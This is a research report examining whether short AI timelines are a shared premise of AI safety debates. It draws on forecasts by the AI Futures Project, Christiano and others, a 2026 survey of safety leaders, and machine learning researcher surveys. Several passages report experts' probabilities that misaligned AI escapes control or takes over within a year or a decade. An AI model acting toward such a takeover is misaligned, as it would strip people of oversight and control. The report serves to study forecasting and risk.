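# Short AI timelines as a shared premise of AI safety debates

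## What an AI timeline is, and what would make one a shared premise

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, including human extinction. Timelines "have become a fixture in communities devoted to AI safety", according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. An AI timeline is a person's set of probabilities for when a stated level of AI will first exist, such as a 10% chance by 2028, 50% by 2035 and 90% by 2080.

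Most people who work on AI safety expect AI that can do nearly all human work within one or two decades. Their debates about what to research, what to regulate and how fast to act may all assume this, or it may just be a belief that most of them hold. If the debates do assume it, a mistake about dates would undermine much of the reasoning in them as well as the forecasts. To tell which is true, we need to know what people are forecasting and how confident they are, and both are easy to misread.

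### Why one date is a poor summary

A timeline can be written as a function *F(t)*, the probability that the stated AI exists by year *t*. The *median date* is the year in which *F(t)* reaches 50%. The *mode* is the most likely year of arrival, when *F(t)* rises fastest. The mode and the median can be far apart, because AI cannot arrive earlier than today but might arrive very late or never. Most people's curves therefore rise steeply for a few years and then flatten over decades.

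A single date can hide whether a forecast is a mode or a median, as the forecasts of the AI Futures Project show. The group is led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and is best known for a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to that scenario, *AI 2027* (2025), explaining that 2027 was their mode and that their medians were somewhat later. At publication, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. When the group published new forecasts, several newspapers reported that it had pushed back its date. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026) replied that the Guardian, the Independent and others had compared an old mode with a new figure built on medians. Kokotajlo's median had in fact moved back, to the end of 2030, but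 part of the reported delay came from switching statistics.

Even the right median leaves out most of what Kokotajlo believed that January. The philosopher Toby Ord describes the full probability curve in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. For AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, the curve peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030. The range from the 10th to the 90th percentile, with a 10% chance on either side, ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. For superintelligence, a higher bar, it ran from 2027 to 2195. Someone who has heard that "Kokotajlo says 2030" would probably not guess that he gave a 10% chance of superintelligence arriving after 2195 or never. Lifland's curve for the full automation of coding, in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), is similarly lopsided, with five years between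 the 10th percentile and the median and more than fifty between the median and the 90th.

Ord thinks a fair amount of the disagreement over timelines comes from people describing different parts of similar probability distributions. For example, one person stresses that AI could transform the world within a few years, and another answers that ten or twenty years is more likely. Both statements are true under Ord's own distribution, which has a median of 2038 and an 80% range from 3 to 100 years.

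How unsure each person is about the date is also separate from how much people's medians differ. A hundred researchers could each name 2033 as a median while allowing for anything from next year to the next century. The field looks a little like this. In a February 2026 survey of safety leaders, half of the medians for AGI fell between 2031 and 2036, a far narrower band than Kokotajlo's own range. Such a cluster is evidence that people share a best guess, but not that they are confident in it. Forecasts with very different medians can also overlap a lot. Ord points out that this is true of the curves that Kokotajlo, the researcher Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, each drew in 2023 for AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs.

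A timeline is also a forecast made at a particular time, usually with a condition attached. By the AI Futures Project's tally, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was around 2070 in 2018 (a reconstruction from an answer on the forecasting site Metaculus), 2027 by the end of 2022, and December 2030 in January 2026. The group's forecasts have since moved earlier again. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave expert-level AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development much. The group had adopted this kind of assumption in August. Its earlier materials had implied that its forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*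 (2026), some members had not allowed for them. Two people who share a timeline with this condition can still expect different futures if one of them thinks governments will step in.

### Timelines to what?

Forecasters also predict different things. A hypothetical system called Clerk runs in a data centre and does any job a person can do on a laptop, better than the best human expert and for less money, but no robot yet exists that could lay bricks or bathe a patient under its direction.

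| Term | What has to be true | Does Clerk qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| AGI (artificial general intelligence) | AI can do most or all human work; each survey sets its own threshold | Depends on the threshold |
| Expert-level AI (the AI Futures Project's "TED-AI") | AI matches or beats the best human experts at nearly every kind of mental work | Yes |
| HLMI (high-level machine intelligence) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | No: bricklaying is a task |
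| Full automation of labour | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | No: nursing is an occupation |
| Transformative AI | AI changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did | Depends on what people do with it |
| Superintelligence (the AI Futures Project's definition) | At virtually all cognitive tasks, AI leads the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional | Not necessarily |

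A forecaster could give 2030 as the median date for Clerk and 2050 for HLMI without contradiction, and a journalist could report either year as the forecaster's date for "human-level AI".

Whether Clerk counts as AGI depends on the definition. If AGI must be able to do 90% of all jobs, Clerk doesn't qualify, because more than a tenth of jobs require physical work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, requires only that AGI can do most economically valuable work, so Clerk might qualify. Clerk doesn't meet Metaculus's four-part definition, which includes robotics. But 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that a system could meet Metaculus's four conditions and still be unable to do most remote jobs, since none of the conditions covers long projects or new scientific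 ideas.

The terms HLMI and full automation of labour come from the AI Impacts surveys of machine learning researchers, and the choice between them can change a forecast by decades. In the 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for every task (HLMI) and 2116 for every occupation (full automation of labour). Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to the time businesses need to deploy the technology, but the survey asked only what would be feasible. 80,000 Hours finds the gap puzzling, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Respondents may have pictured people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, or they may not have thought hard about the question.

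Definitions don't explain all of the disagreement, though. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, still come to very different conclusions.

### How "long" got shorter

The meanings of "short" and "long" have also changed. In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalls that before ChatGPT, people with short timelines saw a real chance of extremely advanced AI within their lifetimes, perhaps in as little as 10 or 20 years, and wanted to start preparing. People with long timelines replied that there was no sign it would arrive in the next thirty years or so, and that bias, surveillance and poor working conditions deserved the attention instead. The claim that advanced AI might come early needed extensive defence. Toner cites a 2016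 post that used 8,500 words to argue for a better than 10% chance of it by 2036.

By 2025, the timelines of company leaders and traditional sceptics ranged from about three to twenty years. Ord puts Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, at the near end. Amodei said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Erdil is at the far end, with a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. People now call Erdil's timeline long, although it would have been considered short a decade earlier.

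Here, a *short timeline* has a median date no more than twenty years ahead, and a *long timeline* has a later median. Some claims need the stricter standard of ten years. Erdil's timeline is short by the twenty-year standard.

A commenter on a forum post about Toner's essay objected that long timelines had shrunk only among people Toner knows in tech circles. The commenter described a room of computational physicists who laughed aloud at the suggestion that AI might soon do their jobs. One anecdote from 2025 is weak evidence about physicists, but the commenter seems right that Toner's range of timelines reflects a particular group, people who already spend their time thinking about advanced AI.

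### The charge

The philosopher Dan Williams, himself a sceptic, writes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that many people in AI and AI safety, and in the overlapping rationalist and effective altruist communities, "have coalesced around" three views. The first is that within a few years AI will automate most of the work of building better AI, and progress will speed up dramatically. The second is that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than the most capable humans at virtually every cognitive task. The third is that such systems will remake the world very soon after they arrive, perhaps fitting a century of technological progress into a decade. Williams calls the three views together the "superintelligence perspective".

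Williams doubts the package but thinks it shouldn't be dismissed. Pioneers of the field and people with impressive forecasting records take it seriously. The length of the software tasks AI can complete has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. In November 2026 a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Williams also thinks the record on AI capabilities favours the believers over many of their critics, including some *superforecasters*, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. On this account, the best sceptical arguments dispute the speed and scale of change but not its direction.

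The further charge is that if nearly everyone in a community expects superintelligence soon, its members will debate what to do about it and stop debating the date. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport writes that after ChatGPT, many rationalists stopped asking what would happen *if* superintelligence came and began asking what would happen *when* it did. Newport also suggests that people who had worried about rogue AI for years eagerly took the chance to feel vindicated, but this is a guess about motives, which Newport presents as an impression. The shift from "if" to "when" is easier to check, because it should be visible in what people write.

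What counts as a moderate AI timeline evidently depends on the audience. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who works on machine learning, describes being the naysayer among San Francisco alignment researchers and "the crazy one" among ordinary programmers, while holding the same opinions in both groups.

Williams's description doesn't translate directly into a claim about timelines, because the superintelligence perspective is a much stronger position than a short timeline. Williams counts Erdil among the responsible sceptics, even though Erdil's median is within twenty years. A survey could find short medians across the whole field without showing how many people accept all three of Williams's views.

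### What "shared premise" could mean

Someone who calls short timelines a shared premise of AI safety may just mean that most people in the field believe in them. Surveys can test that claim, but they can't establish why people agree. There are several possible explanations, none of which would make the belief false. Everyone may have weighed the evidence separately. The agreement may be a *selection effect*, meaning that it comes from who joins the field rather than from members influencing one another. It may come from *deference*, which is adopting a view because someone else holds it, without judging the arguments oneself. Or it may be an *information cascade*, in which people successively copy earlier opinions, so that the agreement of many rests on the evidence of a few.

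The phrase can also describe arguments instead of people. From here on, this report uses the term only in this stricter sense, in which a *shared premise* is a claim that both sides of a dispute rely on, so that the dispute changes or disappears if the claim is false. The number of people who believe a claim doesn't show whether it is a shared premise. Presumably every AI safety researcher believes that the Earth goes round the Sun, but no dispute in the field depends on it.

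A *planning assumption* is a date that people prepare for, whether or not they think it the most likely. For example, a researcher whose median estimate for AGI is 2040 might work as though it were coming in 2030, on the view that effort counts for more if AI comes early, which one commenter on *Broad Timelines* defends. An outsider who saw only the work would probably conclude that the researcher expected AGI in 2030.

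We can test whether a dispute rests on a short timeline by assuming the timeline is wrong and checking whether the dispute remains. Lifland and colleagues, for example, argue that if AI able to replace a company's human researchers is coming in 2027, it is extremely urgent to pause or slow development. An opponent might answer that a pause would take three years to negotiate and would come too late. Both arguments share the premise that such AI will arrive soon. If it were forty years away, a pause would no longer be urgent, and there would be plenty of time to negotiate a treaty. Whether governments could verify a pause would still be worth arguing about, but that is a different dispute.

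In Toner's account of the years before ChatGPT, by contrast, short timelines came up throughout the debate, but one side asserted them and the other denied them, so they can't have been a shared premise. Supposing them false would simply settle the debate in favor of the people who thought preparation was premature.

One difficulty with the test is that some arguments need only a decent chance of early AI, not an early median. If Kokotajlo's median moved to 2050 but he still put a 10% chance on the next couple of years, a case for emergency preparations might still hold. It therefore helps to deny the early median first and the early chance separately. Another difficulty is that the date can't change while everything else stays the same. Ord notes that by 2035 the leading companies, the core technology and the US government could all be different, so a dispute that seems to depend on the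 date may depend on who is leading at that date.

That leaves three questions. Do AI safety researchers share the belief in short timelines, and do they hold it more strongly than other people who know the subject? Do their disputes with one another depend on it? And what happens to the researchers who reject it?

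## What AI safety researchers say about timelines

The best recent evidence on when AI safety researchers expect AGI is a small survey from February 2026. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs an invitation-only meeting, the Summit on Existential Security, for people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival. Before the 2026 summit, the organisers asked attendees when they expected AGI, how likely they thought a catastrophe was, and where the field should put more effort. Fifty-nine attendees let the organisers publish their answers. A few prominent safety researchers have published forecasts under their own names, most of them earlier than the survey's typical answer.

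### The February 2026 survey

The organisers defined AGI as an AI system, or a collection of systems, that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. A job counts as automatable if people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were to judge feasibility, not adoption, so a job that AI could do counts even if employers keep hiring people for it. All 59 respondents named the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI, and 48 also answered an optional question about the year for a 25% chance.

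| | Year of 25% chance | Year of 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 48 | 59 |
| Median answer | 2030 | 2033 |
| Mean answer | 2030 | 2034 |
| Middle half of answers | 2028–2031 | 2031–2036 |
| Earliest and latest answer | 2026–2040 | 2027–2045 |

Forty-three of the 59 respondents (73%) gave at least even odds of AGI by the end of 2035, which makes their timelines short by the ten-year standard. Thirteen (22%) gave at least even odds by 2030. Nobody's median date fell after 2045, so every respondent had a short timeline by the twenty-year standard.

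The organisers drew the line between shorter and longer timelines at 2032, so someone who expected AGI in 2034 counted as having a longer timeline. This cutoff made sense for splitting the sample into two groups of useful size, and the later group was less keen on spending more to prevent a takeover by misaligned AI. But "longer timelines" in this survey refers to dates that most people would call very soon.

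The definition of AGI probably pushed the answers later. Several respondents said they would have named earlier years if the question had left out physical work, and one respondent's date for computer jobs alone would have been one to three years earlier. If that difference is typical, the median date for Clerk, the hypothetical laptop worker, would be between 2030 and 2032.

The typical respondent's probability curve rose steeply at first, reaching 50% only about three years after it reached 25%. But the organisers didn't ask when it would reach 75% or 90%, so the survey doesn't show how many respondents also took seriously the possibility of waiting until 2060 or 2100.

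The same respondents disagreed much more about risk than about timelines. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, but the middle half of answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range from 5% to 95%. Nine respondents put it at 70% or above. Part of this spread comes from different definitions of disempowerment, since some respondents didn't count a future in which AI ran things but human preferences still shaped them.

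People who gave earlier dates tended to see more risk, but the relationship was weak. The correlation between date and risk was −0.25, so differences in dates can account for only about 6% (the correlation squared) of the variation in risk estimates. This is some evidence against the idea that attendees simply share one package of opinions, since they agreed on dates but not on how things will turn out.

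### Who took part

The organisers' write-up described respondents as leaders and key thinkers in the existential risk and AI safety communities. Several commenters objected, including one named Jan, apparently Jan Kulveit, who studies how boundedly rational agents behave and interact. Kulveit argued that the organisers had selected heavily for people who agreed with one cluster of views, which Kulveit labelled "EA/Constellation/Trajan House". EA is effective altruism, Constellation is a research centre in Berkeley, and Trajan House is an Oxford building that has housed several effective altruist organisations. Kulveit guessed that the people invited represent about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

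Kulveit also disliked the order of events. The organisers invited people partly for their views, told them to read memos by some of the cluster's most central figures, polled them, and then reported that leaders in the field agree.

Ollie Rodriguez, who ran the survey, accepted that the attendees were selected in this way and thought it fair for an event about existential risk. Rodriguez replied that the organisers had recommended some memos at the start but soon switched to ranking them by attendees' votes, and that some of the recommended memos did worse in the voting than others. Rodriguez did not have the full data but thought many people had probably filled in the survey before reading any memos. By Rodriguez's account, the effect was real but smaller than Kulveit had suggested.

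The complaint about the memos matters less for timelines than for the rest of the survey. The memos Kulveit had in mind argued for more work on the danger of people using AI to seize power. They could easily have influenced the answers about where to put resources, but they had no obvious bearing on forecasts of the year in which AI will be able to do 90% of jobs. The complaint about invitations applies to every question, including the one about dates.

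Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought that Rodriguez had missed Kulveit's point. An event about existential risk will of course attract people who worry about it, but many people who worry about it don't belong to the cluster in question. Ngo listed five other groups:

- people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations and among the most pessimistic
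- people around Pause AI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful systems
- academic machine learning researchers who work on safety
- people who study the risks that arise from many AI systems and institutions interacting, among whom Ngo counts both Ngo and Kulveit
- people around Anthropic, who tend to be more favourable towards racing to build AI

An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five groups were decently represented. Ngo was more concerned about seniority, arguing that each group has only a few real thought leaders and that an event as big as the summit averages their answers with those of many other people. Ngo thought a better test of diversity would be whether the organisers had invited the strongest critics of the consensus from each group, and guessed that the summit would get a middling score.

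Better sampling might not have produced later dates. Amodei's timelines are among the shortest published, and including more people from Anthropic might well have moved the median earlier. Few people around MIRI and Pause AI seem to think there is plenty of time, although their goal of stopping the development of advanced AI would also make sense if they expected it in 2060. Academics are the group most likely to have moved the median later.

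A bigger shift might come from counting people who don't call their work AI safety. Another commenter, who writes as titotal, pointed out that people who worry about present-day harms and don't think AGI is imminent often call themselves AI ethicists, and are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. Whether to include them depends partly on how the field is defined. The survey missed only parts of the field if "AI safety" means work on preventing catastrophes from very advanced AI, but most of it if the term covers all work on making AI less harmful.

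### Forecasts from named researchers

The AI Futures Project's forecasts are the easiest to follow over time, because the group explains each revision. In its April 2026 update, Kokotajlo moved his median for the *automated coder* forward to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. This milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Both also moved their medians for expert-level AI earlier by about a year and a half.

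Kokotajlo and colleagues based the revision mainly on work by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of the software tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's improved measurements had shown time horizons growing faster than the old ones did, and new models had kept up the fast trend. Kokotajlo therefore cut the estimated doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Kokotajlo's best guess had been that an automated coder would need to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time, but after seeing how capable Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was, Kokotajlo reduced this to one-year tasks.

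A calculation simpler than the group's real model shows how much each change matters. If the time horizon doubles every *d* months, it takes *d* × log₂(*H*/*h*) months to grow from today's horizon *h* to the required horizon *H*. Cutting *H* to a third saves about 1.6 doublings (log₂3), or a little over six months if each doubling takes four months. Cutting *d* from 5.5 to 4 shortens the remaining wait by 27%. The faster doubling time comes largely from measurements, while the lower required horizon is a judgment about how impressive one model was.

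Kokotajlo and colleagues also gave some weaker reasons. Coding agents had become far more useful and popular, and the annualized revenue of Anthropic's Claude Code had passed $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies also kept insisting, publicly and privately, that automated AI research was coming even sooner than the group thought. The group gave this a little weight, reasoning that if nobody at the companies expected an automated coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it. They added that many other researchers have longer timelines. To the extent that the group updated on other people's opinions, their forecast and those people's forecasts are not fully independent evidence.

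By November, the group thought expert-level AI about as likely as not to arrive before 2028, provided that nobody slows development much.

Paul Christiano also gave a forecast in November. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. He led alignment work at OpenAI, later became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and now runs the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that in September Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Two months later, speaking as a private citizen, he put numbers on that risk in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

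According to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano thinks that on the current trajectory, without a slowdown, there is about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. Christiano put the risk that AI takes over within that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and said it would be significantly higher if developers moved as fast as they could. The main reason is that companies are automating AI development, which could rapidly increase the amount and quality of the work that goes into building the next system.

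Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, comments that Christiano might have described nearly the same world in 2016, apart from the timing. Christiano's theory of how AI could become dangerous has apparently changed little, but he told Patel that a hypothetical risk at some point in the future had become a severe one over the next six to twelve months.

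Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year is compatible with several median dates, so his median can't be inferred from that figure alone. If the chance stays at one in three in each following year, as long as superintelligence hasn't arrived, the probability that it exists after *t* years is 1 − (2/3)*ᵗ*, which reaches 50% after about 1.7 years, in mid-2028. But the coming year might be unusually risky, because automated research will either take off soon or run into an obstacle. If the chance then falls to 5% a year, the median is in mid-2033.

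Estimates of takeover risk can also imply something about timelines. In the discussion of the February survey, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research and posts as Buck, gave about a 35% chance of an AI takeover within ten years. A takeover requires AI capable of it, so Shlegeris must think there is at least a 35% chance that such AI arrives within ten years. Shlegeris's estimate for that is presumably a good deal higher, unless Shlegeris thinks takeover is nearly certain once it becomes possible.

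Some published forecasts are later than these. Ord's median of 2038 would fall in the latest quarter of the summit's answers, and Erdil's 2045 would match the latest, although neither used the summit's definition of AGI. People who publish forecasts are also probably not typical, because a researcher who still expects AGI in 2033 has less to announce than one whose date has just moved by eighteen months. The published forecasts are good evidence that some influential safety researchers expect superhuman AI within a few years, but weaker evidence about how many of their colleagues do.

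### Other surveys of safety researchers

Other surveys are less useful for dates, but they help show how much the answers depend on who is asked. In 2021, *Existential risk from AI survey results* collected safety researchers' views on how great the risk was, but not on when AI would arrive. A commenter who tried to compare the answers with other estimates found that they covered different periods. One estimate stopped at 2070, and Ord's covered the next hundred years.

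*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) drew on about 125 alignment researchers, more than twice as many people as answered the survey before the summit. They came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and around twenty smaller organisations and programmes, including some for newcomers to the field. The summit's organisers, by contrast, had set out to gather leaders.

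*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with researchers chosen for their variety of opinion and background, their seniority, and how easily the interviewer could reach them. The author warns that the sample may not represent the movement and includes nobody from MIRI, one of the groups on Ngo's list. The interviewees' most common criticisms of their own movement included insularity and a lack of independent thought. These criticisms were not specifically about timelines, but if they are right, the number of researchers who share a widely held view in the field will overstate the evidence for it.

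Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh polled a panel of 14 or 15 alignment researchers, including the blogger Scott Alexander and the philosopher Jeff Sebo, on disagreements about alignment. In July 2026, their *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* invited forum readers to answer the same questions. These include whether safety benchmarks will become useless and which kinds of research should get the next dollar. Respondents say how strongly they agree, so the polls produce percentages of agreement and no median dates.

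The instructions tell respondents to assume that claims about the future concern roughly the next two years, unless a statement says otherwise, for example by referring to the period after AGI. This default is weak evidence of short timelines, since a short window makes any forecast easier to answer and check. One reader, Vasco, declined to take part because too much depended on definitions, and could see AGI as something that had already happened or never would, depending on what the word meant.

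### How uniform is the belief, and among whom?

All 59 summit respondents expected AGI within twenty years. If they had been a random sample from a large population in which 5% had long timelines, the chance of finding none would have been 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, so we could be fairly confident that at most about one person in twenty in that population had a long timeline. But the sample wasn't random, so the calculation applies at most to people like those who attended and agreed to publish their answers, roughly the leadership of the part of AI safety closest to effective altruism.

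Estimating how common short timelines are in the wider field takes some guesswork. Kulveit puts this cluster at about 30% of the field's thinking. If it also makes up about 30% of the field's people, and all of them have short timelines, then short timelines are the majority view as long as about 29% of everyone else shares them. That seems very likely, because everyone else includes the people around Anthropic and MIRI. For 90% of the field to have short timelines, about 86% of everyone else would have to share them. That may also be true, but nobody has shown it, and the academic researchers on Ngo's list are the most likely exceptions.

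The agreement is also weaker for nearer dates. About a quarter of the summit's respondents had medians more than ten years away, and more than three-quarters gave less than even odds by 2030. Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year would probably have looked extreme to many of them in February. It might look less extreme now, since they answered before the AI Futures Project's revisions and most of the year's progress. If the typical respondent's median has since moved a year and a half earlier, as Kokotajlo's and Lifland's did in April, it is now around 2031 or 2032.

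## What machine learning researchers and forecasters say, and how large the gap is

People outside AI safety generally expect human-level AI to arrive later than people in the field do. The best evidence comes from the AI Impacts surveys of machine learning researchers and from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public whom the Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks for forecasts. The headline dates from these sources range from 2047 to 2116, while the safety leaders' median in *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* was 2033. But the respondents were asked different questions, and small changes in wording have moved answers by decades.

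### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed machine learning researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), it invited about 20,000 people, nearly everyone who had published at six leading venues the year before, and offered each participant $50. Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question. Most questions went to random subsets, so 1,714 people gave dates for HLMI (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people) and 774 gave dates for the full automation of labour.

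Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), fitted a probability curve to each respondent's answers and averaged the curves to get the group's forecast. The average probability of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. Because this method averages probabilities rather than dates, the typical respondent's own median date need not be 2047.

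The forecast date for HLMI barely changed between the 2016 survey (2061) and the 2022 survey (2060). Over the next year or so, which included the release of ChatGPT, it moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

A commenter on Katja Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) was sceptical of any survey with a 15% response rate, since researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened this one. Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that 95% of the people who started the survey finished it. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which puts a rough upper limit on the share who were safety researchers.

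Grace's strongest check used only respondents who had hardly thought about such machines. Their median estimate of the risk of human extinction or similar was 5%, the same as everyone else's. This tested the risk answers, so it supports the dates only indirectly. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expect HLMI sooner than others do, but they were only 84% as likely as the average invitee to respond, so a sample without this bias would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

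The December 2024 survey had over 1,000 respondents, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median respondent thought AI would not solve an unsolved maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, the same month the survey came out. The 2054 date is for a single task, not for HLMI. AI Impacts repeats its questions almost word for word, so the 2024 survey should also have a more recent HLMI estimate than the 2023 survey's 2047. The comparisons below use the 2023 results.

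### Why "all tasks" came 69 years before "all occupations"

The averaged curve for the full automation of labour reached 50% in 2116, which is 69 years after the curve for HLMI did. Since an occupation is a bundle of tasks, it should have got there no later. For any year *t*, then, we should find

P(full automation by *t*) ≥ P(HLMI by *t*).

The answers came out in the opposite order in 2016, 2022 and 2023, more than sixty years apart each time. This doesn't mean that any respondent contradicted themselves, because AI Impacts randomly assigned the two questions to different people. But the two groups should have had similar opinions, so the difference must come from the questions.

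Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they point out two differences besides the wording. One is that AI Impacts told only the HLMI group to assume that science would continue without major disruption. A respondent who feared a world war might therefore have given a later date for full automation, but this could explain the 69-year gap only if respondents thought such a disaster quite likely.

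The other difference looks more important. Respondents asked about full automation first forecast when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable, and estimated when that would happen. Occupations can't all be automatable until that one is, so this estimate set the earliest date they could consistently give for full automation. The HLMI group didn't have to name a difficult task, so they may well have pictured ordinary ones when asked about "every task".

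Averaging also widened the gap. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) went back to the raw answers. Among respondents asked when the chance would reach 50%, the median answer was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for full automation. That 50-year gap is still very large, but it is smaller than the 69-year gap between the averaged forecasts. Opinion on full automation was also polarised. For 2080 and 2100, many respondents' fitted curves were close to zero and many others were close to 100%. The averaged date of 2116 falls between these two groups and doesn't describe either very well.

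This bears out a complaint by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, who asked more than 4,000 AI researchers about their attitudes to the technology. They criticise surveys of predictions for hiding how uncertain researchers are and how much they differ. (Grace's reply to comparisons between the two surveys is that O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of only 4%.)

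AI Impacts also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. This is much closer to the 24-year forecast for HLMI than to the 93-year forecast for full automation, which is some evidence that the HLMI forecast better reflects what researchers believe. The evidence is limited, since one area of AI could reach human level long before machines can do everything.

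Adamczewski prefers to pool the answers to the two questions, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that pooling is an improvement, but also found that people report the HLMI date far more often than the later one, so someone who knows the survey only from a headline has probably heard the earlier of two conflicting answers.

### Naming a year or naming a probability

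AI Impacts also varied the format of its timeline questions. Half of the respondents named the years by which they gave HLMI a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other half gave the probability that it would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. Grace and colleagues found that the 50% date was 17 years away for people who named years and 34 years away for people who gave probabilities, though both formats should reveal the same underlying beliefs.

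The raw answers also depend on how the question was framed. Respondents asked how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 50% chance of arriving gave a median answer of 20 years. When respondents were asked for the chance of HLMI within a given number of years, the median answer was 30% for 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years.

Nobody has established why the question's format changes the answers. People asked for the year by which HLMI has a 90% chance of arriving may assume that it will arrive, while people asked for a probability can give a low one. The format alone made a difference of 17 years, more than the 14 years between the safety leaders' median (2033) and the machine learning researchers' headline date (2047).

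The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines vastly better than people at all professions would exist within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years. Of those asked about the argument that AI doing nearly all research would speed up technological progress more than tenfold in under five years, 29% thought it likely to be right and 47% thought it unlikely. So a machine learning researcher might agree with a safety researcher about the date of human-level AI and still reject much of what Williams calls the superintelligence perspective, in which vastly superhuman systems follow quickly.

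### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

LEAP's experts include AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists. The panel gave its forecasts for AGI in its eighth wave of questions, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI here means a commercially available system that passes two tests:

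- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

A footnote in the same post gives a harder test, in which AI must beat the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Clerk, the hypothetical laptop worker, would pass both tests.

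The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. If it does, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, but put the 50% date slightly earlier, at 2047.

It would be easy to read this as saying that experts give even odds of AGI by 2050, but 2050 is the median only *if* AGI arrives this century. Let *G(t)* be the probability of AGI by year *t* on that condition. The overall probability is then

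*F(t)* = 0.8 × *G(t)*.

*F(t)* reaches 50% when *G(t)* reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. This is halfway between 50% (2050) and 75% (2065), so a straight line between those points gives about 2057. If the superforecasters' curve has the same shape, their overall median is about 2054.

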